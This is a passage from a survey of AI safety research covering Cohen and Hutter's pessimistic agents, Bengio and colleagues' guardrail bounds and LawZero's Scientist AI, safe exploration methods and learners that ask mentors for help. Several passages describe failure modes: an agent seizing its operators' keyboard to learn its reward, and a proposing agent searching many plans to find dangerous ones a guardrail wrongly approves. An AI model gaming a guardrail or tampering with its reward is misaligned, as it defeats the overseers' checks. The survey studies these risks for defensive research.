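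Cohen and Hutter also apply the idea to an agent that is unsure whether its reward is the number somebody types at a certain keyboard or how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which hypothesis is true. A pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses would value seizing the keyboard no higher than it is worth under the second, which is presumably little, since the operators would be unhappy about it. Cohen and Hutter don't claim to have settled the matter, and say that such reassuring arguments need more rigour than worrying ones.

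### A bound for independent data

Bengio and colleagues separate judging safety from choosing a policy. One system proposes an action, and a *guardrail* estimates how likely the action is to cause harm and blocks it if the estimate is above a limit.

Their simpler bound assumes that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. For each proposed action, the guardrail finds the hypothesis with the largest value of

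posterior × probability of harm

and uses that hypothesis's probability of harm as its estimate. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, the estimate is never below the true probability.

With enough data, the true hypothesis has the highest posterior. If the guardrail selects another hypothesis, that hypothesis has a smaller posterior, but its posterior multiplied by its probability of harm must be at least as large as the same product for the true hypothesis. Its probability of harm must therefore be larger than the true one, so any error in the estimate is an overestimate.

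This works only if all the hypotheses predict different data, because otherwise the truth may never get the highest posterior. Suppose that B is true, so wiping the disk is certain to cause harm. If the risk under A is 0.001, multiplying each hypothesis's posterior by its risk gives 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 for A and 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for B, so the guardrail selects B and blocks the wipe. But if the risk under A is 0.02, A's product is 0.0198. The guardrail then selects A and outputs a risk of 0.02, and more data won't correct this because A and B predict the same data.

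### A bound that allows equivalent hypotheses

The other bound doesn't need independent data, so it can cover an agent whose actions affect what it observes. It also allows several hypotheses to predict the same data, as A and B do. It is therefore the one that applies to the disk.

The argument starts from the fact that misleading evidence can lower the posterior of the true hypothesis, but seldom by very much. For any δ between 0 and 1, the probability is at least 1 − δ that the true hypothesis's posterior never falls below δ times its prior.

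Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share whose price is 1 divided by the posterior of the true hypothesis. They prove that the expected price never rises, so nobody can expect to profit by buying the share. The price therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, because if the chance were higher, an investor could profit on average by buying at the start and selling if it got there. If B is true and has a prior of 0.01, the price starts at 100 and has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 2,000, a posterior of 0.0005.

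The guardrail then ranks the hypotheses by posterior. It keeps each one that has at least a share α of the combined posterior of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it. Its estimate for an action is the highest probability of harm that any of these hypotheses gives. If

α < δ × (prior of the truth)

then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time. With that probability, the truth's posterior stays above α. Since all the posteriors add up to 1, the truth also has at least a share α of any combined total, so the guardrail keeps it.

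In the disk example, B ranks second and the combined total is 1, so the guardrail keeps B as long as α is at most 0.01. But if B is true and δ is 0.05, the guarantee requires α to be below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005.

Setting α at 0.0005 rather than 0.01 allows for misleading evidence. Suppose the program looks in three folders, each of which independently contains an old temporary file with probability 0.9 under A and 0.3 under B. If the program finds such a file in the first folder, B's posterior falls from 0.01 to about 0.0034, and a guardrail with α at 0.01 drops B. With α at 0.0005, the guardrail would drop B only if all three folders contained such files, which would lower the posterior to about 0.0004. If B is true, the probability of this is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, which is within the theorem's 5 per cent limit.

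The table gives the results for several settings before the program looks in any folder, assuming that the guardrail's limit on risk is low.

| Setting | Hypotheses kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.95 | A | The agent wipes the disk |
| β = 0.99 | A and B | The agent holds or asks its mentor |
| α = 0.05 | A | The guardrail allows the wipe |
| α = 0.01 | A and B | The guardrail blocks the wipe, but one misleading file would change this |
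| α = 0.0004 | A and B | The guardrail blocks the wipe and, if B is true, has at least a 95 per cent chance of always doing so |

Bengio and colleagues show that the limit on how far bad luck can lower the truth's posterior can't be improved in general. In their example, a rival hypothesis gives the first observation a probability of 1, while the truth gives it a probability of δ. The observation therefore occurs with probability δ, and when it does, the truth's posterior falls to roughly δ times its prior. Later data never raise it again, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions from then on.

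A designer can't check the condition on α directly, because it depends on the prior of the true hypothesis, and the designer doesn't know which hypothesis is true. But they can decide how improbable a danger to guard against. If δ is 0.05, guarding against any hypothesis with a prior of at least one in a million requires an α below one in 20 million.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested both bounds on a bandit with ten arms. The agent knows which of ten features each arm has, but not which features are valuable. An arm's average payoff is the number of valuable features it has, and individual payoffs vary randomly around that average. There are 1,024 possible sets of valuable features, and the agent starts by treating them as equally probable.

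If any single payoff exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The best-paying arms are therefore the most dangerous, just as a company's most profitable action might be its riskiest. An episode also ends after 25 steps or when the guardrail blocks every arm. The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, with several limits on the estimated risk of an explosion.

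| Guardrail | How it estimates the risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True hypothesis | Uses the hidden list | Almost no deaths with strict limits, many with a limit of 0.1 |
| Average | Averages over the posterior | No deaths with strict limits, many with looser ones, and generally less reward than with the hidden list |
| Independent-data bound | Uses the hypothesis with the largest product | Few deaths and little reward |
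| Dependent-data bound | Uses the highest risk in the set | Depends strongly on α |

A limit of 0.1 is dangerous even if the guardrail uses the true probability of harm, because an agent that takes a 10 per cent risk at each of 25 steps has a 93 per cent chance of dying.

When α was close to 0, the dependent-data guardrail kept many hypotheses and blocked almost every arm, so the agent seldom died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the guardrail blocked few arms and the agent often died. The extra risk increased reward, except that with a limit of 0.1, the highest values of α led to such early deaths that reward began to fall. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like simple averaging, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse.

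The researchers also measured how often the estimate was at least as high as the true risk. Each list had a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing once α is above about 0.001. The estimates were high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees, mostly because of the safer arms. When an arm had a true risk of 0.5 and α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger, which the overall rate doesn't show.

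The experiment is a good measure of how much payoff an agent loses by being cautious, but a weak test of whether caution works better than averaging. The hidden list came from exactly the prior that the agent used, which is ideal for averaging. Explosions also depended only on the payoff, so any two lists that predicted the same payoffs for every arm predicted the same danger. The bandit therefore had no pair of hypotheses like A and B.

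### When the truth is not on the list

Both constructions assume realizability. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen without it, using a fair coin and a learner that considers only two biased ones. Suppose its hypotheses give heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Each head multiplies the odds favouring the first by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Over time, the odds swing repeatedly to both extremes. Whenever there have been 20 more heads than tails, the learner favours the first hypothesis by more than 3,000 to 1, although both are false. A cautious set would then contain only that hypothesis unless α was below about 0.0003.

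Adding false hypotheses is much less dangerous than leaving out true ones. Bengio explains that an extra hypothesis can at worst make the system too careful, because the true one is still included and predicts the harm. Without the true hypothesis, the system can be confidently wrong. The omission is also hard to notice, since a neural network that generates hypotheses will almost never produce hypotheses it assigns low probability. Bengio suggests searching beyond the network's own guesses and including every theory in the scientific literature. The system should then miss only hypotheses that people have missed too.

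Cohen and Hutter point out that an agent could, in principle, consider every world-model that a computer can simulate. It would then be hard to object that the truth was missing. But with so many hypotheses, each has a tiny prior. Under a simplicity prior, a true hypothesis 100 bits long has a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. With δ at 0.05, Bengio and colleagues' guarantee would require α below 4 × 10⁻³².

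### Far-fetched hypotheses and the harm of refusing

An α that small lets hypotheses that nobody would take seriously block actions. Suppose the true hypothesis has nearly all of the posterior, and a variant differs from it only in predicting that the next action causes a disaster. The variant fits all the data so far. If it takes k extra bits to write down, its posterior is 2⁻ᵏ times that of the true hypothesis. The guardrail would keep variants of up to 10 extra bits with α at 0.0005, and up to 104 extra bits, enough for 13 characters of computer text, with α at 4 × 10⁻³². Many harmless actions would probably have a variant that short, and the guardrail would block them all.

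A simple theory can fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. Bengio and colleagues don't have a limit on how much this would hamper the agent, and they list it as an open problem. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. Each demonstration would rule out hypotheses under which the demonstrated action is always disastrous, but it couldn't rule out a hypothesis under which the action becomes disastrous tomorrow. The mentor would help most if the prior already made such sudden changes very improbable.

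Refusing to act can also cause harm. Under the earlier hypothesis C, leaving the disk alone crashes the hospital's patient monitors. A guardrail that examines only proposed actions would block the wipe because of B and ignore C. If it also counted refusal as an action, it might find that every option is harmful under some plausible hypothesis.

How much harm refusals do depends on the system's job. They might only slow down a system that proposes experiments for scientists to run, but they could kill people if the system were flying a damaged aircraft. Developers whose guardrail refuses too often will also be tempted to raise α until the system becomes useful, which would remove the least probable hypotheses first, including B.

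The objection about far-fetched hypotheses seems to me the most serious so far, because it follows from the same mathematics as the guarantee.

### Calculating the bound and searching for its errors

Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical only when its world-models are very simple. Bengio and colleagues hope to train neural networks to estimate the posteriors. Most of the computation would then happen during training, so the guardrail could answer quickly in use. With more computing power, the estimates could approach the exact posterior without extra data. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio considers this a major attraction because the guardrail could get safer as computers improved, whereas most catastrophic scenarios get worse as AI becomes more powerful.

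Besides estimating the posterior, the guardrail has to find the most alarming of the plausible hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the set of plausible hypotheses is much harder than approximating the posterior. A failed search is dangerous because the guardrail allows the action whenever it finds no plausible hypothesis that predicts harm, whether none exists or the search missed one.

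The agent that proposes the actions may also learn to exploit errors in the estimate. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous plan in every 1,000. That is a good record for plans that arrive at random, but an agent that generates 10,000 dangerous but profitable plans will find about ten that pass, and it can submit one of those. Training that rewards the agent for getting plans approved would be enough to cause this, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive. Bengio and colleagues leave this problem open as well.

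### What LawZero has built since

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its main programme, *Scientist AI*, aims to build a system that predicts what will happen but has no goals of its own, and to use it as a guardrail for other systems. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, and proposes to pursue intelligence while limiting the other two.

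LawZero wants to change the usual training process by labeling the training text to distinguish "A wrote X" from "X is true", and by training the system to predict instead of training it by reward. With these labels, the system can learn that people say certain things without learning to say them itself.

In July 2026, LawZero published a formal safety case for this predictor. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require that the effects of the predictor's answers on the world never serve as a training signal. Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

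P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

To define R, they group all possible predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that R is tiny because a serious catastrophe would require the predictor to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. Both arguments are plausible, but the safety case includes no measurements of either number.

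The new guardrail compares the risk of answering or acting with the risk of abstaining. This partly addresses the objection about refusals. If wiping the disk had a 2 per cent chance of causing harm and leaving it alone had a 30 per cent chance, the guardrail would allow the wipe.

However, it compares risks averaged over the posterior instead of relying on the most cautious plausible hypothesis. Averaging makes the calculation easier and stops far-fetched hypotheses from blocking actions, but it also gives up the protection that the committee example was meant to provide. In the disk example, an honest predictor would report a 1 per cent risk whether or not the disk held the hospital's records. The guardrail compares odds, so it might still block the wipe if its threshold was strict. If holding off had a risk of 0.1 per cent, wiping would multiply the odds of harm by about ten.

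The safety case also assumes realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that ordinary language, mathematics and computer code can together express every known scientific model. Their safety case doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and they leave open whether the posterior would reflect the relevant dangers. The theorem therefore addresses the fear that a predictor might develop hidden aims, but it doesn't help when the data are equally compatible with safety and disaster.

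So far the programme has produced more theory than working software. The safety case lists what the labelling process must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it and reports no experiments with a trained predictor. One experimental paper from LawZero studies a different question and finds that language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect artificial disturbances in their own internal activations, often with perfect accuracy.

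In an interview recorded in April 2026, Bengio went further and argued that the predictor could be the basis of a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that critics doubt the approach would be so solid in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter. The July safety case does not cover agents built on the predictor. Such an agent could test a great many plans against the predictor's estimates and find one that the predictor has misjudged through ordinary error. The guarantee does not protect against this.

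## How can a learner explore when a single mistake may be irreversible?

A guardrail that blocks every possibly catastrophic action also stops the learner from finding out which of those actions are harmless. To find out, the learner has to *explore*, which means trying actions whose results it can't yet predict. A bad trial usually wastes only a little time or loses a little reward, but some trials lead into a *trap*, a state from which the learner can never get back to good outcomes.

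### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a single decision called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has seen indicates which is which.

Suppose each step in Heaven gives a reward of 1 and each step in Hell gives 0. In one possible world, the left action leads to Heaven and the right action to Hell. In the other, the two are swapped. The worlds look the same to the agent until it chooses, so it must choose left with the same probability p in both. Over T steps, its expected regret is (1 − p)T in the first world and pT in the second. These add up to T, so in at least one world its expected regret is at least T/2, half of the reward it could have earned.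 Running for longer doesn't help, because the agent can't undo its first step.

A safe third action wouldn't solve the problem either. If staying put gives a reward of 0.5 per step, an agent that always stays put avoids Hell but still has a regret of T/2 in both worlds. Plaut and colleagues conclude that no learner can guarantee good results without further assumptions. They therefore let the agent ask a mentor, as Cohen and Hutter did with their pessimistic agent.

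Most theorems about learning assume that no mistake is irreversible. Some assume that the agent periodically returns to the start, like a video game character. If that happens every 10 steps, an agent that chooses Hell once loses a reward of 10, which hardly matters over 1,000 episodes. Others assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake.

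Another approach is to measure regret only from the agent's present state onwards, as Cohen and Hutter do when they compare their agent with its mentor. An agent in Hell then has no regret, because every action there gives the same reward.

### What thorough exploration does to an agent

Even this lenient standard can require dangerous behaviour. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that eventually act optimally in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Let V(h) be the discounted reward that the agent can expect after a history h, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V*(h) be the most that any policy could expect from there. The agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment,

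V*(h) − V(h) → 0 with probability 1

The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that no course of action brings V close to 1, which would mean nearly maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any event E, an asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause E or eventually lose every recognisable opportunity to cause it. If E is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because in the real world even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction.

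The proof uses the opposite of the doomsday twin. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action n times and never tries it again. Another environment matches the true one exactly so far, but gives maximal reward forever after the next try. The agent has to become optimal in that environment too, so it can't stop trying. If each try has a probability of at least ε of causing E, the chance that E hasn't happened after n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.01, this is about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000 tries.

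Cohen and colleagues tested three agents designed for this kind of optimality, or for a weaker version that requires it only on average over time. The agents explored a 10 × 10 grid, in which each square had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever, until they fell into traps.

The theorem doesn't limit how long an agent can survive, and a designer can avoid its conclusion by giving up asymptotic optimality. For example, a Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward may stop exploring. Suppose one action always gives a reward of ½, while another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability ½ to the second action never giving a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability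 that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103, and further trials are no longer worthwhile.

Stopping seems reasonable here, but the agent's prior determines when it stops. In Heaven or Hell, the data give no evidence about which action to try, so a Bayesian agent would choose based on its prior and end up in one or the other.

### Going only where return is possible

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) restrict the agent to places from which it can probably return home. The designer chooses a home state and a safety level δ. A policy is δ-safe if, when the agent is recalled at a random time, some return policy would bring it home with probability at least δ. This probability is averaged over the agent's beliefs about what its actions do.

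The agent needs a single return policy that works across all the worlds it considers possible. Suppose the way back from a ledge is equally likely to be the left path or the right one, and a wrong guess is irreversible. Any return policy has only a 50 per cent chance of success, so visiting the ledge is unsafe at any δ above 0.5, even though a way back exists in both worlds.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel impose a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Any policy that meets this condition is still δ-safe, but the agent may reject some safe routes.

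They tested the method on a simulated rover in a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only slopes of up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. The table shows how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed in 15,000 steps, measured as a reduction in entropy.

| Safety level δ | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
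| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 |

Without a safety constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, so here it learned more even at the strictest of these safety levels. But a δ of 0.98 still leaves a 2 per cent chance that the rover never gets home, and at a δ of 1 it couldn't explore at all.

The method needs a lot of prior knowledge. The rover had satellite measurements of the terrain, knew which slopes it could climb, and could measure heights from a distance, so it could learn that a crater was a trap without entering it. Moldovan and Abbeel say that an agent usually needs beliefs that link different places, so that it can learn about an action before taking it.

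### Growing a safe set

An agent that can't observe danger from a distance may still be able to approach it gradually. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) describes SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for the best setting of a device without testing an unsafe one. One application uses data on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in injured rats, where a bad setting can be painful and slow recovery.

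SafeOpt starts from settings that somebody already knows are safe. It also assumes that the result can't change by more than L for each unit of change in the setting, where L is the *Lipschitz constant*. Let l(x) be a lower confidence bound on the result at a tested setting x, d(x, x′) the distance to a new setting x′, and h the lowest acceptable result. The algorithm accepts x′ as safe if

l(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

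Suppose h is 2, L is 1, and the result at setting 10 is at least 5. The algorithm can then accept every setting within 3 units, from 7 to 13. If it tests 13 and the result is at least 4, it can go 2 units further, to 15. If the lower bound at 13 is only 2.5, it can go only to 13.5. Its steps get shorter as the results approach the limit.

Now suppose L is really 3. The result at setting 12 could be as low as 5 − 3 × 2 = −1, although the algorithm has accepted that setting as safe. With the right value of L, it would have accepted only settings from 9 to 11.

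Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt tests only safe settings and eventually finds nearly the best setting it can reach by such steps. Besides the safe starting points and L, the proof assumes limits on the measurement noise and on the function's *norm*, a measure of its overall complexity. SafeOpt may still miss the best safe setting if reaching it requires crossing a dangerous region.

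In practice, users rarely know these limits. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), previous implementations seem to have replaced the justified error bounds with a convenient constant, usually 2, so the guarantee no longer holds. It also cites earlier experiments in which a wrong limit on the norm led to significant safety violations. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) avoids the norm by assuming that L is known and the noise is bounded, and applies this method to a real automotive controller. But *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) points out that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm.

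Some methods explore in gradual steps and also require that the learner be able to return. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) extends SafeOpt to a rover that must be able to reach each new place safely and get back. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) applies the same two requirements to more complicated physical systems. Its agent also samples near the edge of the known safe region, where new measurements are most likely to expand that region.

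### A budget for harm

A *constrained Markov decision process* has a cost for harm as well as a reward for success. The learner looks for a policy π that solves

maximise expected total reward of π, subject to expected total cost of π ≤ d

The designer chooses the limit d. Because harm is measured separately from reward, no amount of reward can justify exceeding that limit. The designer also has to specify what counts as harm, and the learner needs some way to observe or predict it.

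Because the constraint applies to an average, it can permit a catastrophe. If destroying the records has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.05, a policy that destroys them in 5 per cent of episodes satisfies the constraint. *SB-TRPO* (2025) therefore argues for a budget of zero when the agent must never enter an unsafe state. A zero budget makes learning harder, because the agent needs some level of violation to make progress. That level is around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, around 10 on a pushing task, and well below 1 on some others.

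Two recent theorems give stronger guarantees, but only under certain conditions. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm that, with high probability, runs only safe policies after an initial estimation phase. Violations during that phase are bounded but not zero, and the limit on the phase's length grows with the square of the number of states. This may be acceptable when the harm is minor, but a catastrophe during the estimation phase would be as irreversible as a later one.

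*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, every policy the learner tries, including exploratory ones, keeps a positive margin on every safety constraint with probability at least 1 − Tδ over T rounds of learning. To guarantee a total chance of failure below 1 per cent over 1,000 rounds, δ has to be below 0.00001.

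### A shield with something to fall back on

A *shield* monitors a learner's proposed actions and substitutes a safer one when necessary. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, build one from a model of the environment and a cautious policy that already works. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the learner take an action only if

cost so far + pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost < d

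The estimate assumes that the learner takes this action and then switches to the cautious policy. Suppose the budget is 5 and the cost so far is 2, with no discounting. An action with an estimated remaining cost of 2.5 is acceptable, because the total is 4.5. If the estimate is 3.5, the total of 5.5 exceeds the budget, so the cautious policy takes over. The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty, so the shield intervenes sooner where the model is less reliable.

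The learner practises new behaviour inside the model, where mistakes are harmless. Each practice run ends when the shield would have intervened, and the learner receives the reward the cautious policy would be expected to earn from that point. It therefore learns to act without the cautious policy wherever it can safely earn more. It also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain places, which improves the model and gradually lets the shield permit more.

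The cautious policy can come from a simulator or from logged data. With a simulator, the designer needs a limit on how far its predictions can differ from reality, and the policy must stay within budget in every world consistent with that limit. With logged data, training penalises the policy for entering situations the data cover poorly. Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER then stays within budget in every episode, with high probability, while its average regret falls towards zero. The proof also assumes known limits on how abruptly the environment and the costs can change.

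SOOPER stayed within budget throughout learning in five simulated tasks whose physics differed from the physics used to train the cautious policy. It performed about as well as or better than every other method tested that also stayed within budget. On a navigation task, it started from a policy trained on 2 million logged steps, again stayed within budget, and outperformed all the other methods.

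The researchers then tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. SOOPER started with a policy from a simulator and continued learning on the car. Over five repetitions, it roughly doubled the original policy's reward and satisfied the safety constraint throughout. It also improved safely when the starting policy came from about ten minutes of logged driving.

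This is good evidence that a shield can allow useful learning on a physical machine. But the constraint limits average cumulative cost, so a learner can satisfy it even if some runs do damage. The car also started afresh in each episode, and Wendl and colleagues say learning from a single run without resets remains an open problem.

### When both hypotheses still fit

In the disk example, hypothesis A (the files are leftovers) and hypothesis B (they are the hospital's only records) fit the data equally well, and B has a probability of 0.01. Suppose the maintenance program can't ask anyone, and destroying the records counts as a loss of 1. The table shows what each method would do.

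| Method | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Keep return possible | Holds, because it can't restore a wiped disk under either hypothesis |
| Grow a safe set | Wipes if the disk seems similar enough to disks it has wiped safely |
| Limit average cost to 0.05 | Wipes, because the expected cost is 0.01 |
| Shield with a model | Holds if the model treats B as plausible and the budget is strict |
| Train in a simulator | Wipes if every simulated disk held leftover files |

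Only the first method protects the records even if the program's hypotheses don't include B, because it forbids the wipe whether or not A is true. For this to work, the program's model must represent wiping as permanent, and its definition of returning home must include everything that matters. Otherwise, a rover could crush something irreplaceable on the way and still count as having returned home safely.

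Assuming smoothness helps when there are warning signs close to the danger. A slightly excessive dose of a drug may cause mild symptoms before a larger one causes serious harm. But a pressure vessel may work perfectly until it bursts, and a disk with the only copy of some records may look almost exactly like one with a spare copy. L limits how sharply safety can change between similar cases. A designer who sets it too low rules out the sudden change that the catastrophic hypothesis predicts, which amounts to giving that hypothesis a prior of zero.

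A shield has the same weakness if its model leaves out the dangerous possibility. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues measured uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagreed. This measure works when the networks make different predictions in unfamiliar situations. The networks that Khanzadeh and colleagues trained on coloured digits had apparently all learned colour instead of shape. Networks that shared such a mistake would disagree little, so the measured uncertainty would be low.

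In a simulator, the program can learn from destroying hospital records without harming anybody, but only if some of the simulated disks contain them. If there are signs that distinguish these disks from the others, the program can learn to check for those signs before it wipes anything. Without such signs, it can still learn how bad the loss would be, but not how probable it is for the real disk, because the simulator's designers chose what share of the simulated disks hold hospital records.

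## When should a learner ask for help, and what does asking guarantee?

A learner with no safe experiment to run may still be able to ask someone. Whether a question is worth asking depends on the *value of information*, which is the expected value of acting with the answer minus the expected value of the best action without it.

In the disk example, let p be the probability of hypothesis B, that the disk holds the hospital's only records, and L the loss from wiping them. With a true answer, the program wipes the disk under A for 10 and holds under B for 0, so it expects 10(1 − p). Without an answer, it can expect 10(1 − p) − pL from wiping or 0 from holding. The answer is therefore worth the smaller of

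p × L and 10 × (1 − p)

The first amount is the expected loss that the answer prevents if the program would otherwise have wiped the disk. The second is the reward that the answer makes available if the program would otherwise have held. With p at 0.01 and L at 50, the answer is worth 0.5, less than the 1 that the program gives up to get it. With L at 10,000, the answer is worth 9.9, and a larger L can't raise this because the program can always hold.

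The calculation needs a value for p, and the program may have no sound basis for choosing one. Some learners therefore decide when to ask by using a rule that needs no probabilities.

### Predict only when the hypotheses agree

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know". It sees the right answer only after it says "I don't know". The learner must keep the probability of ever making an inaccurate prediction below a chosen limit. It must also keep the number of "I don't know" answers below a fixed bound, even if an adversary picks the cases.

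If the list of hypotheses is finite and the answers contain no errors, a simple method is enough. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers so far. When they all agree about a new case, it gives their shared prediction, and otherwise it asks for help. Each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with N hypotheses asks at most N − 1 questions.

One of their examples is a bar where one regular starts fights and another, when present, prevents them. Suppose the regulars are Ana, Ben and Cleo. There are then six hypotheses about who has which role. The table shows the owner's situation over three nights.

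| In the bar | Remaining hypotheses that predict a fight | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| All three | None of 6 | Predicts no fight |
| Ana and Ben | The 2 in which Cleo is the peacemaker | Says "I don't know", then sees no fight |
| Ana | 1 of the remaining 4 | Says "I don't know", then sees a fight |

Only one hypothesis is left, that Ana starts fights and Ben prevents them, so the owner can now predict whether there will be a fight on any night. With 20 regulars there are 380 hypotheses, so the owner has to ask at most 379 questions, even though more than a million groups could turn up.

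In the disk example, A and B disagree about wiping, so this learner would ask even if B had a probability of one in a billion. That makes it very safe, but it can also ask a huge number of questions. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 disks holds the records and nothing the learner can see distinguishes it from the rest. The learner may have to ask about 1,023 of them. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum's *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* uses a case of this form, in which each object has n yes-or-no features and the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 questions. With 20 features, that is more than a million. A learner that always guesses "leftover files" asks no questions and makes only one mistake, but that mistake destroys the records.

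Allowing a learner a few mistakes sharply reduces the number of questions it needs to ask. Sayedi and colleagues prove that a learner with N hypotheses that may make k mistakes needs at most (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1)) questions. With a million hypotheses, the limit is 2,000 questions if one mistake is allowed and 300 if two are. The learner follows the majority of its hypotheses when only a small minority disagrees, so a mistake eliminates nearly the whole list. However, the method doesn't distinguish between keeping a useless disk and wiping a vital one, so it can't ensure that its mistakes are harmless.

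A learner also needs to ask more questions when the answers are chance outcomes. Li and colleagues' coin-learning method needs ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) observations to estimate a probability to within ε, with at most a δ chance of a larger error. Estimating a risk to within 0.001 with 99 per cent confidence takes about 2.6 million observations.

Taylor and colleagues considered this kind of learner for AI alignment because it can guarantee zero serious errors. They point out that efficient versions exist only for simple classes of hypotheses, and that the guarantee holds only if the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers. Another version tolerates some violations of this assumption, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear hypotheses.

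### An adviser who avoids traps

A learner that acts must also consider where its actions lead. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) considers an agent in a world with traps. The agent can hand over a single action to an adviser and watch what the adviser does. It has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the adviser's behaviour.

The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-run value and must take the best long-run action with some minimum probability. This doesn't require much skill. In a bandit problem without traps, an adviser who picks arms at random would qualify.

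The agent divides time into intervals. At the start of each one, it draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and plans as if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser would have some chance of taking that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the adviser never enters a trap. Otherwise the agent delegates to the adviser. It updates its beliefs on everything it sees and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

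Suppose the adviser would wipe the disk half the time under A and never under B. The program would otherwise wipe the disk itself, but it delegates the decision because the adviser would never do so under B. If the adviser wipes the disk, B is false. Each time the adviser declines, the odds for B double, because declining is twice as probable under B. If it declined seven times in a row, the odds would rise from 1:99 to 128:99.

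Kosoy proves limits on both regret and delegation. If the agent's planning horizon becomes 16 times longer, the limit on total regret grows by a factor of 8 and the limit on delegations roughly doubles, so the agent needs help less often as the horizon grows. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, it can eventually outperform its adviser.

The threshold η is a weak point. The regret bound contains a term proportional to η times the number of hypotheses, so it is useful only when η is far below each hypothesis's prior probability. In the disk example, a threshold above 0.01 would discard B before the program asked for help. The method also requires a finite number of states and an exact posterior, which is impractical for most real problems.

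### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) do not compute a posterior in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In their model, an agent's payoff at each step is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and its overall chance is the product of the payoffs. An agent with a 99.9 per cent chance at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Because a good average is not enough, they require the agent's total extra risk, compared with that of the mentor it can ask for help, to approach zero.

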